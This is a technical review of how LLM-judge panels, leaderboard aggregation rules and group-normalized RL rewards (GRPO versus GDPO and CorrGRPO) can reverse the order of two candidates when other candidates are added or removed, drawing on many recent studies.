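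In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten Llama3-70B answers to each question. The comparisons contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38% of the problems in MATH. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but both models date from 2024.

Those percentages include every question with at least one cycle, and ten answers form 120 groups of three. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of 0.9% per group would affect 64% of questions. The real rate per group was probably higher, because a single odd comparison can create several cycles.

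In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8–4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge, but 33–50% of articles had at least one cycle. On Mistral-Small's worst article, 30.4% of the groups formed a cycle, above the 25% expected from coin flips.

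Newer judges have not always been more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 date from 2025, and the strongest judges available now could have different rates from all three.

Contradictory comparisons persist in larger pools. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should come first. In simulations based on the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons became more consistent as the number of cases grew. With real cases, consistency levelled off, so the share of groups of three that formed a cycle stayed roughly constant. The number of cycles therefore grows with the number of groups of three, which rises from 120 to 1,140 when the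 pool grows from 10 to 20 cases. Rankings from repeated runs still agreed more closely as the pool grew, so a stable ranking can rest on many contradictory comparisons.

One cause of cycles is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), it affected more than 96% of prompts when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Comparing each pair in both orders helped with less biased judges, while a structured checklist reduced the contradictions only slightly. Open models also show the bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open models and found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts.

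### Estimating which judges are reliable

A panel can cancel some of these errors, and several studies compare rules for combining its judgments. All of these studies kept the candidates fixed, so their results show how accurate each rule is but not how often it produces reversals.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose BT-sigma, a version of the Bradley–Terry method that estimates each judge's reliability without human labels. It assumes that

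probability that judge k prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(x) − q(y)) / σₖ))

where q is an answer's quality and σₖ measures how unreliable judge k is. A judge with a large σₖ gives probabilities near 50% even when two answers differ greatly in quality. The method looks for the qualities and reliabilities that best fit all the comparisons. Judges with many cycles fit any set of qualities badly, so they usually end up with a large σₖ and little influence.

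When every judge has compared every pair, BT-sigma amounts to a weighted Borda count, for the same reason that ordinary Bradley–Terry training matches the unweighted Borda count. It ranks the answers by average win probability, weighting judge k's probabilities by 1/σₖ. A new candidate can therefore change the order of A and B in the same way as under Borda count. It can also change the weights, because BT-sigma estimates them from comparisons among the candidates.

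Qian and colleagues had eight small open models judge 16 summaries of each of 100 articles and six replies in each of 60 dialogues. BT-sigma's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human rankings of the summaries, compared with 0.494 for ordinary Bradley–Terry and 0.452 for averaging the judges' probabilities. On the dialogues, the figures were 0.598, 0.585 and 0.546.

The gap between ordinary Bradley–Terry and averaging is puzzling, because the two must give the same ranking when they use the same probabilities for every pair. The most likely explanation is that the researchers corrected for position bias before fitting the Bradley–Terry models but not before averaging. The panel also gained little over its best member, Gemma-2-9B, which alone reached 0.504 on the summaries with ordinary Bradley–Terry. BT-sigma's practical advantage is that the developer doesn't need human labels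 to find out which judge is best.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is an imperfect guide to reliability. If most judges consistently favour long answers, BT-sigma will rate them as reliable.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Majority voting treats each judge as a separate piece of evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead model how the judges' votes depend on one another. If the correct label is y and judge j votes Jⱼ, which is 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

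exp( sum over judges of hⱼ(y)·Jⱼ + sum over pairs of judges of Wⱼₖ(y)·Jⱼ·Jₖ )

Here h describes each judge's tendency to vote 1, and W describes which judges tend to vote 1 together. Both can depend on the correct label.

A poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives an example in which the majority vote can be misleading. Judge 1 votes 0 and judges 2 and 3 vote 1, so the majority label is 1. But if judges 2 and 3 usually agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1, their agreement is evidence for 0 and can outweigh the vote count.

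The researchers tested ten judges, including three Claude models and two from OpenAI, on whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. They estimated the models from the judges' votes, without the correct labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same W for both labels | Ising, separate W for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
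| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | **91.2%** |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | **79.2%** |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | **80.6%** | 80.1% |

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the overlap, but not always by much. On toxicity, the estimated dependence was 0.44 to 0.57 between judges from the same company and 0.30 between judges from different companies. On summaries, two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than judges from different companies were.

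The experiment varied the number of judges and the amount of data used to estimate the model, and labelled each item separately. Other items can't affect an item's result once h and W are fixed, unless the developer adds items and estimates h and W again.

Changing the panel can matter as much as changing the pool. Awuni and colleagues found that each of the four model families they studied favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other panels gave a different result from a panel balanced across the families in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons.

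### Borda, Copeland and other rules on the same judgments

Hu and colleagues propose removing cycles before ranking. Their method adds up the judges' pairwise votes, then removes all cycles by discarding comparisons that together have as few votes as possible. Finding the best comparisons to discard is slow for large pools, so they use an approximation. They tested the method with three small judges choosing among ten answers from Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. The average score was 57.0, compared with 54.9 without the removal step and 53.7 with majority voting.

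The method is more accurate, but its winner still depends on the candidate pool. Suppose two of three judges prefer A to B. The developer then adds C, and all three judges prefer B to C and C to A. The two judges who prefer A to B now contradict themselves, which is plausible given the cycle rates above. The method discards A's narrow win over B and ranks the answers B, C, A. Adding C has changed the winner from A to B, even though C did not win.

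Gupta and Kumar used several rules to rank eight summarization systems from each judge's comparisons. For each of the four judges, win rate (which gives the Borda order), Bradley–Terry and Copeland agreed equally well with human rankings. A rule that removed cycles did better with one judge and worse with another. Each difference was 0.071 on Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings. With eight systems, that means one pair out of 28 was ordered differently, which is far too small a difference to choose a rule by.

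In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models rank all six models' answers to each question, including their own. They combined the rankings under several rules and compared the results with a ranking based on human votes. The table gives the average agreement per question on a test of general reasoning.

| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
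|---|---|---|
| Kemeny–Young | **0.367** | **0.362** |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.322 |

Kemeny–Young chooses the ranking that disagrees with the judges on the fewest pairs. It leads this table, although another rule in the study, Dodgson's, reached 0.370 on Kendall's τ. Copeland beats Borda on one measure and loses on the other. For every rule shown, agreement varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation about as large as the average or larger. The comparison therefore gives no clear reason to prefer Copeland to Borda. Because it used the same six candidates every time, it also can't show which of the two is more stable.

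### Why agreement with people does not reveal reversals

A fixed pool produces only one ranking, so it cannot reveal a reversal. If people prefer B to A in the A-to-E example, min-max matches that preference in the pool of five. The developer could not tell from that result that the same rule picks A when D and E are absent.

Measuring agreement in both pools is not enough either. Xie and Alanwar give a formula for changed decisions that also applies to pairs of answers:

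share of pairs reversed = share wrong in the first pool + share wrong in the second − 2 × share wrong in both

If a rule orders 30% of pairs wrongly in each of two pools, between 0% and 60% of pairs may have reversed from one pool to the other. In the batching experiment, a standard measure of accuracy differed by at most 0.033 between grading individually and grading in batches, even though 11–22% of decisions changed from one batch to another.

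A developer therefore has to compare each pair's order in one pool with its order in the other. If the judges see the whole list, the developer must run them again, and some verdicts will change by chance. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice. They squared the shift in log-odds after the new option was added, then subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeated runs. If the noise is independent from run to run, the result averages zero when the new option has no effect. None of the panel studies compared the order of pairs between pools.

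## Leaderboards recomputed with models added or removed

A leaderboard ranks AI models by combining their results on many tasks or metrics. The tasks or metrics are the judges, and the models are the candidates. Many leaderboards publish their full score tables, so anyone can delete a model, reapply the combining rule and check whether the remaining models change order. A model's score on a task usually doesn't depend on which other models were tested, in which case any reversal must come from the rule.

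Several well-known leaderboards use Borda count or something close to it. HELM, a family of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), long ranked models by mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. This gives the same order as Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues report that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, also uses Borda count, although it ranked models by their average scores as recently as 2024. HELM's newer leaderboards, such as the one in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), instead report each model's mean score, which does not change when other models are added.

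Within-pool normalization appears on leaderboards too. TabArena, a live leaderboard for models that work on tables of data, shows five measures side by side. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives the best model on each dataset a 1 and the median model a 0, and scales the others in proportion, with a minimum of 0. A weak new entry can therefore change other models' scores by moving the median.

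The effect of removing models can be calculated easily from a table that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, which gives 11 models' scores on five tasks with very long inputs. If a tie counts as half a win, Gemini 2.0 Flash wins 35 of its 50 comparisons and Palmyra X5 wins 33.5. Removing GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon Nova Lite, which both have fewer wins than either, puts Palmyra ahead by 27.5 to 27, because Gemini had won eight of its ten comparisons with those two models and Palmyra only six. By mean score, Gemini leads by 0.527 to 0.525 whether or not they are included.

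The rates at which leaderboard rankings reverse don't carry over directly to AI judges scoring answers. A leaderboard collects models from many developers over several years, while a best-of-n pool holds answers that one model wrote to one question. Those answers may be much more alike, which would produce more near-ties. Each task on a leaderboard acts as a judge, and there are often dozens of tasks, whereas a developer might have three reward models. Leaderboard scores are also fixed, so they can't show how a judge that reads the whole list might score one answer differently after seeing another.

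### Adding weaker models to the leaders

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, which then ranked 37 models on 16 tasks. They found that OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL held the first two places, but which came first depended on whether the table included Cohere Medium, a smaller Cohere model.

The researchers argue that this should be common. Developers tend to release a model in several sizes, and the smaller versions usually have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse on every task. Rival models beat those smaller versions on only some tasks.

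Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, made the first systematic measurement of how adding models changes a ranking. They studied 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate, including three versions of HELM. On each, they ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves. They then used a search program to look for the set of weaker models, from the other four fifths, that would disturb this ranking the most when added. They recorded the share of pairs of top models that switched order and the furthest that any top model moved, as a fraction of the furthest it could have moved.

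On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved at least half the possible distance. On a benchmark that rates the aesthetics of AI-generated images, adding models reversed the order of 40% of the pairs in the top fifth. That benchmark had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models, and 40% was four of their ten pairs.

These are worst cases, since the program could choose which weaker models to add. They show how much damage a changing pool can do but not how often it happens. The search was approximate, so a more damaging set may exist.

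#### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt compared this sensitivity with how much the tasks disagree, which they call diversity. With n tasks and m models, they define it as

W = 1 − 12·S / (n²·(m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. If every task ranks the models identically, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 0. If the tasks' rankings are unrelated, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 1.

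More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to added models. The correlation was 0.61 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by reversed pairs and 0.50 when they used the largest move. Part of this correlation is mathematically necessary, since only tasks that disagree can produce a reversal. The evidence is also weaker than it would be with 11 independent benchmarks and complete data. Seven of the benchmarks are versions of one benchmark for image generators, three are versions of HELM, and the researchers had to fill in missing scores to calculate W.

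They report a similar trade-off for seven benchmarks that average raw scores, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77. It would be easy to conclude that averaging is just as sensitive to added models, but this part of the study added none. Instead, it replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. If a fraction α of the answers is left alone, a model's expected score on the task becomes

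α · (original score) + (1 − α) · (score from guessing)

The second term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the order. The first term shrinks the gaps between models, just as a smaller weight on the task would. The test therefore measures how much the ranking depends on the tasks' weights. It allowed extreme changes, with α at 0.01 or lower. When the researchers kept α at 0.1 or above, the largest move on the seven benchmarks still ranged from 18% to 71% of the possible distance.

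When the judges on a panel disagree, adding or removing candidates can change how a Borda count orders the others, and badly chosen weights can distort a ranking based on a fixed weighted sum.

### Three metrics on HELM MMLU

Gordienko and colleagues ran the leaderboard experiment closest to a small panel of judges, again using HELM MMLU's accuracy, running time and output length as the judges. For each of the 57 subjects, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on the three metrics, then added one more model and ranked them again.

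In high-school world history, adding Llama-2 changed the order of third to fifth place, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 other models and finished last overall. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, while Qwen1.5 rose from fourth to third and GPT-3.5 from fifth to fourth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus by one place on running time and didn't affect GPT-3.5. The two GPT-4 models kept first and second place.

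At least one pair of models reversed order in 44 of the 57 subjects (77%). The share of pairs that reversed could be far smaller, because 15 models form 105 pairs in each subject.

The reversed pairs must also have been close to begin with. A new model can change the gap between two others by at most one place on each metric. If all three metrics rank the same model higher, the pair can't reverse, so at most two metrics can shift the gap towards a reversal. Claude-3-Opus must therefore have led GPT-3.5 by no more than two thirds of a place on average.

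To avoid such reversals, Gordienko and colleagues recommend pairwise majority where a condition such as single-peakedness holds.

### Replaying the history of forecasting leaderboards

In both experiments, the researchers chose which models to add. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) instead examines what happened when real entries arrived. It covers leaderboards that test how well models forecast series of numbers, such as electricity use, that were not in their training data. The largest, GIFT-Eval, ranked 128 entries on 97 tests built from 28 datasets.

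The "bystander test" replays a leaderboard's stored history one update at a time, skipping any update that changed the leaderboard's tests. For each remaining update, it counts how many pairs of entries switched order, including only entries that were already in the top ten and whose own result files did not change. Four leaderboards had a history that could be replayed.

| Leaderboard | Rule | Updates replayed | Updates with a reversal | Pairs reversed |
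|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Average rank | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | Average rank | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME | Average rank | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| All four | | 226 | 31 | 43 |

About one update in seven reversed the order of two existing entries that had not themselves changed. On 7 September 2026, for example, GIFT-Eval added three entries from unrelated organizations. Three older entries had average ranks of 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 without the new entries, and 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15 with them, so the order of all three reversed.

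An average rank above 20 is enough for fourth place because the leading models do badly on many individual tests. TabArena has the same pattern, and Tschalzev and colleagues calculated that a model finishing sixth on every dataset could come first there by average rank. When the leaders' ranks on individual tests are this spread out, a new model will often rank between two of them.

Some of the newcomers ranked above the entries whose order they reversed. In seven of the 20 cases on GIFT-Eval, however, the new entry finished below both members of the pair, based on the listed places. Those seven are the clearest examples of a losing candidate changing the order of the candidates above it.

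Some of the 43 reversals matter less. TIME sorts its public page by a different rule, so its 13 reversals occurred in a column that doesn't decide the order. Three of those 13 involved two entries that briefly had the same scores on 96 of 98 tests. Four of GIFT-Eval's reversals happened before it adopted its current rule. On Chronos Benchmark II, replacing the results of models trained on the test data with a standard model's reduces the count from eight to four.

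Sikder and Pillutla also changed GIFT-Eval's pool themselves. Removing a single entry from outside the top ten reordered the top ten in 28 of 121 cases. Adding a near-copy of an existing entry, with every error multiplied by 1.000001, reordered it in 42 of 128 cases. The smaller fev-bench was steadier, with its top ten reordered by two of 30 removals and eight of 40 near-copies. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing an influential model can also reorder many of the others on leaderboards built from people's votes between pairs of models.

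#### The geometric mean

The researchers repeated the replay with a pool-independent rule. It divides an entry's error on each test by the error of a fixed baseline that repeats the previous season's values, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. No pair of entries changed order in any of the 226 updates.

This had to happen because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, so the rule scores each entry by a fixed sum of its own log errors. The zero confirms that nothing else in the replay was moving the entries, as the control did in the nested-pool test.

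With the geometric mean, however, one dataset can dominate a comparison, because a model's error can be many times larger than a rival's. Average rank limits this effect because a model can't rank lower than last. Among the 45 pairs of models in GIFT-Eval's top ten, a single dataset supplied more than half of the estimated variance in 28 pairs under the geometric mean, but in only three under average rank. Plain averages showed a similar weakness in Shevchenko and colleagues' benchmark.

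### How small a difference the datasets can detect

The three GIFT-Eval entries that reversed in September were within 0.26 of a place of each other. To judge whether such a gap means anything, Sikder and Pillutla calculate a leaderboard's resolution. For two entries, this is the smallest true difference that a significance test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

resolution = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × standard error of the average difference

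The two t values come from a standard table and add to about 3.0 for GIFT-Eval. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if the organizers had picked other, equally suitable datasets. Tests built from the same dataset tend to favour the same models, so the calculation treats GIFT-Eval's 97 tests as 28 independent sources of evidence. The leaderboard's overall resolution is the median across the nine pairs of adjacent models in its top ten.

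GIFT-Eval's resolution was 6.8 places, while the median gap between neighbours was 0.91. The top ten spanned 11 places. After correction for nine comparisons, the test could not separate any entry from the one directly below it. Detecting the median gap reliably would take about 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300. On the other three leaderboards in the replay, the resolution was 3.6 to 19 times the median gap.

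Most reversals happen between entries that are too close for the data to separate. Under average rank, one new entry changes the gap between two others by at most one place on each test, so it can only reverse a pair that is less than one place apart. That is far below the resolution, the smallest gap the data can separate, which is 6.8 places. Five of the nine gaps between neighbors in GIFT-Eval's top ten were less than one place. On fev-bench, a newcomer reversed the second and third entries, which were 0.13 percentage points apart, when the resolution was 7.5 points.

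A leaderboard that can distinguish smaller differences between models should therefore have fewer reversals, but nobody has tested this directly. One leaderboard in the study, BOOM, could separate all nine pairs of adjacent models if each of its 2,554 series counted as independent evidence, but the researchers did not replay its history.

A single new entry changes the gap between two others by less than one place, but these small changes can add up. GIFT-Eval grew from 128 to 170 displayed entries in the ten weeks after the main analysis. In that time there were eight more reversals between untouched pairs, seven of them between the same two entries. Zhang and Hardt's search, which could add dozens of models at once, shows how large the combined effect can be when all the changes go in the same direction.

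### Whether reversals between near-ties matter

If the datasets don't show a clear difference between two models, a reversal replaces one poorly supported ranking with another. Leaderboard readers can handle this by ignoring small gaps. Sikder and Pillutla suggest showing a top tier containing the leader and every entry that a statistical test can't distinguish from it. On GIFT-Eval, this tier has three entries under average rank but 16 or 17 under the geometric mean, depending on the test, so the choice of rule still affects which models are in the top tier.

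A tier is less useful to a developer who needs one answer. Best-of-n selection returns the leading candidate even if it is ahead by only a hundredth of a place, so the other candidates in the pool can determine which of two near-tied answers wins. Little is lost if the two are equally good, but the developer can no longer explain the choice by pointing to the judges' scores for those two answers, and someone who controls the other candidates may be able to influence it.

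The leaderboards provide less evidence of changes in first place than in lower places. None of the 22 reversals on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench involved first place. GIFT-Eval's leader was 4.25 places ahead of the runner-up in September, too far for the addition of any one model to reverse their order. The clearest case of a changed winner is the one Perlitz and colleagues found on HELM. That was probably a near-tie too, because when they drew new random sets of HELM's tasks, neighbouring models at the top switched places about 22% of the time.

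Whether a near-tie on a leaderboard resembles a near-tie between two answers depends on the judges' purpose. Resolution treats the datasets as a sample from a larger population and measures whether another sample would give the same order. This approach suits a panel of similar judges who all assess the same quality. Such a panel would usually have a much coarser resolution than GIFT-Eval, because five judges provide far less evidence than 28 datasets.

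It doesn't suit a panel in which one judge scores correctness and another scores clarity. The developer chose those two judges to cover the two qualities that matter, not as a sample from a larger group. More judges of the same kind might only confirm their scores, and the order of two answers would still depend on how much weight correctness gets relative to clarity.

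## Training experiments with rewards scaled against the group

When a developer uses judges to train a model, the candidate pool is the group of answers the model writes to one prompt, typically between 2 and 16. Each answer gets a number, instead of one answer being picked as the winner. This number sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer, and the most common methods calculate it by comparing the answer with the rest of its group. Whether the other answers can reverse the order of A and B depends on whether the developer rescales the judges' rewards before or after adding them together.

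### Adding the rewards first

The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. With several judges, developers usually apply it in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. Each judge gives every answer a reward, and the developer adds up each answer's rewards using fixed weights.
3. The developer subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total.
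4. The developer divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage(x) = (total(x) − mean total in the group) / (standard deviation of the totals in the group)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Steps 3 and 4 subtract the same number from every total and divide by the same positive number, so they can't change the order, and GRPO ranks answers exactly as a fixed weighted sum does. In the A-to-E example, A ranks above B in both groups, with advantages of 0.93 and 0.46 in the group of three and 1.32 and 1.00 in the group of five.

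The group still determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Suppose we add a fourth answer that both judges give a perfect 10. The mean total rises from 12 to 14, so B, with a total of 13, now has a negative advantage. A remains ahead of B, but training now discourages B instead of encouraging it.

The size of each update also depends on the group. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) derives, for a single pass-or-fail reward, that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO maximize a reweighted success rate instead of the plain average over prompts. With 16 answers per prompt, the paper's formula gives about twice as much weight to a prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves as to one it solves half the time.

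The division can do damage when every answer in a group fails the main test. If the developer has also added a bonus of 0.01 for something minor, that bonus is the only difference between the totals, and dividing by their standard deviation produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1. The order of the answers stays the same, but the small weight that the developer chose for the bonus has no effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied this problem in agents that carry out long tasks and rarely succeed. A small extra reward for accurate predictions made their training collapse, but the damage was mild when the researchers left out the division.

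### Rescaling each reward first

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO loses too much information by adding the rewards before scaling them against the group. Their main example has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO's advantages | GDPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
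| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With only two answers, GRPO's advantages depend only on which answer has the higher total reward. An answer that passes both tests when the other passes neither gets no more credit than one that passes a single extra test. GDPO instead normalizes each judge's rewards separately, subtracting their group mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then adds the results. This gives the answer that passes both tests twice as much credit as one that passes a single extra test. GDPO then rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't affect the order within a group because every answer is rescaled in the same way.

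Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can distinguish between answers with equal totals, but it does so only when the judges' standard deviations differ, and those depend on the rest of the group. In one of their examples, two answers pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. Because each answer passes exactly one test, the two rewards have the same standard deviation and cancel once normalized. GDPO therefore gives all three answers an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does.

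Researchers have also applied this idea to training with AI judges. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) propose the same order of operations for a model that identifies aircraft, flowers and pets. One of the rewards is a grade from 0 to 10 given by another model. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions that AI judges score for accuracy, coverage and language. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses GDPO to train an image generator on a learned preference score and a pass-or-fail checklist. The paper's stated reason is that in a plain sum, the reward that varies most dominates the standard deviation, and good weights are very hard to find.

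### How groupmates reverse the order

GDPO's normalized rewards are z-scores, so its advantages in the A-to-E example, before the batch step, are the z-score totals from the earlier table. A leads in the group of three, and B leads in the group of five. This follows from the lead formula in the same section as the table, with the standard deviation of each judge's scores in the group as its spread.

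The same reversal can happen with the pass-or-fail rewards in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which gives one point for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. If a share p of the group passes a test, the standard deviation of that reward is √(p(1 − p)). Compare a correct answer that is too long with a wrong answer that is short enough. Under GDPO,

lead of the correct answer = 1/√(c(1 − c)) − 1/√(s(1 − s))

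where c is the share of correct answers in the group and s is the share of short ones. The correct answer leads when c is further from one half than s is. The table shows the advantages in two groups of 16, the group size in the experiment. (In the first group, one of the correct answers is short.)

| Group | Correct but long, GRPO | Wrong but short, GRPO | Correct but long, GDPO | Wrong but short, GDPO |
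|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 8 short | 0.63 | 0.63 | **1.65** | 0.62 |
| 8 correct, 15 short | −0.88 | −0.88 | −2.87 | **−0.74** |

Under GRPO, the two answers tie in both groups because each has a total of 1. Under GDPO, the correct answer scores higher than the other in the first group but much lower in the second, where it is the only answer over the limit.

A developer who cares more about correctness might reduce the weight on length to 0.75. GRPO then favours the correct answer in every group. GDPO still favours the wrong answer in the second group, by 1.10, and would do so unless the weight fell below about 0.48.

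The same happens with graded rewards. Ye and colleagues illustrate GDPO with a group of three answers. The first has rewards of 0.20 and 0.85, the second has 0.82 and 0.18, and the third's rewards vary. GRPO always puts the first ahead of the second because its total is higher, 1.05 against 1.00. Under GDPO, the first leads the second by 0.67 if the third answer scores 0 and 0.5, but the second leads by 0.62 if the third scores 0.5 and 0. The third answer comes last in both cases.

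Some of these reversals cancel out over many groups, but the relative weight of each reward still shifts with the model's own output, as it does with z-scores in a large pool. For example, GDPO penalizes each answer over the length limit more heavily as such answers become rarer.

### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with the correctness and length rewards. The length limit was 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

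| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO's largest gain over GRPO was 6.3 percentage points, for the smallest model. But neither method made any of the models more accurate on AIME than before training. Both mostly shortened the models' answers, and GDPO lost less accuracy. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in seven of the 12 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie.

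GDPO's very low rates of overlong answers fit the derivation, since its penalty for them grows as they become rare, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. When they reduced the weight on length for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, it made little difference, and the share of overlong AIME answers clearly rose only at 0.25. The threshold of 0.48 in the second group above would help to explain this for GDPO, but GRPO was similarly insensitive, so there must be another cause as well. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the length limit is much easier to satisfy than correctness, so the model learns it first whatever the weights are.

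In a second experiment, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Over five runs, the 1.5B model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. Part of this gain could come from a better balance between the rewards. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so a plain sum gave correctness a range six times as wide. Fixed scales for each reward could also have corrected this imbalance, but the comparison didn't include them.

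It did include a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That version reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. This seems to conflict with *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where leaving out the division prevented a collapse. The tasks and rewards were very different, so neither result settles whether developers should divide by the group's standard deviation.

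In a third experiment, on programming, GDPO's programs passed more tests than GRPO's on all four benchmarks when training used two rewards. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes tests of four versions of GDPO with up to five rewards. None beat the team's existing method, and the team concluded that normalizing every reward had diluted the signal from correctness. The evidence is limited because one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

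#### Giving one reward only when another is earned

*What Broke & Why* recommends giving the secondary rewards only to correct answers. Liu and colleagues had tested a form of this on the 7B model, giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

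The condition also prevents reversals in this experiment, although the paper does not mention this effect. An answer can now earn the length point only if it also earns the correctness point. When two answers earn different rewards, one is therefore at least as good on both rewards and better on at least one, so the judges never disagree about which is better. The lead formula then implies that the other answers in the group can change how far ahead the better answer is, but not which answer is ahead.

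This protection depends on correctness being pass-or-fail. Suppose a judge grades correctness from 0 to 1 and the developer gives the length reward to any answer above 0.5. A long answer graded 0.9 would again beat a short one graded 0.6 on correctness but lose to it on length, and which one ranks higher overall could depend on the other answers in the group.

#### Changing only the size of the update

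Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also found that rewards with large scales dominate GRPO's standard deviation, but they corrected this without changing the order of the answers. Their method adds the rewards and subtracts the mean, as GRPO does, then divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards instead of their raw variances. Every advantage in a group is therefore GRPO's advantage multiplied by the same positive number, so the correction changes only the relative influence of different prompts.

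The researchers trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards with fixed weights. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | **28.05** |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | **36.39** |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | **45.56** |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | **51.49** |

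GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest size, and CorrGRPO beat both every time. At least on these tasks, developers could get better results than GRPO's without giving up pool independence.

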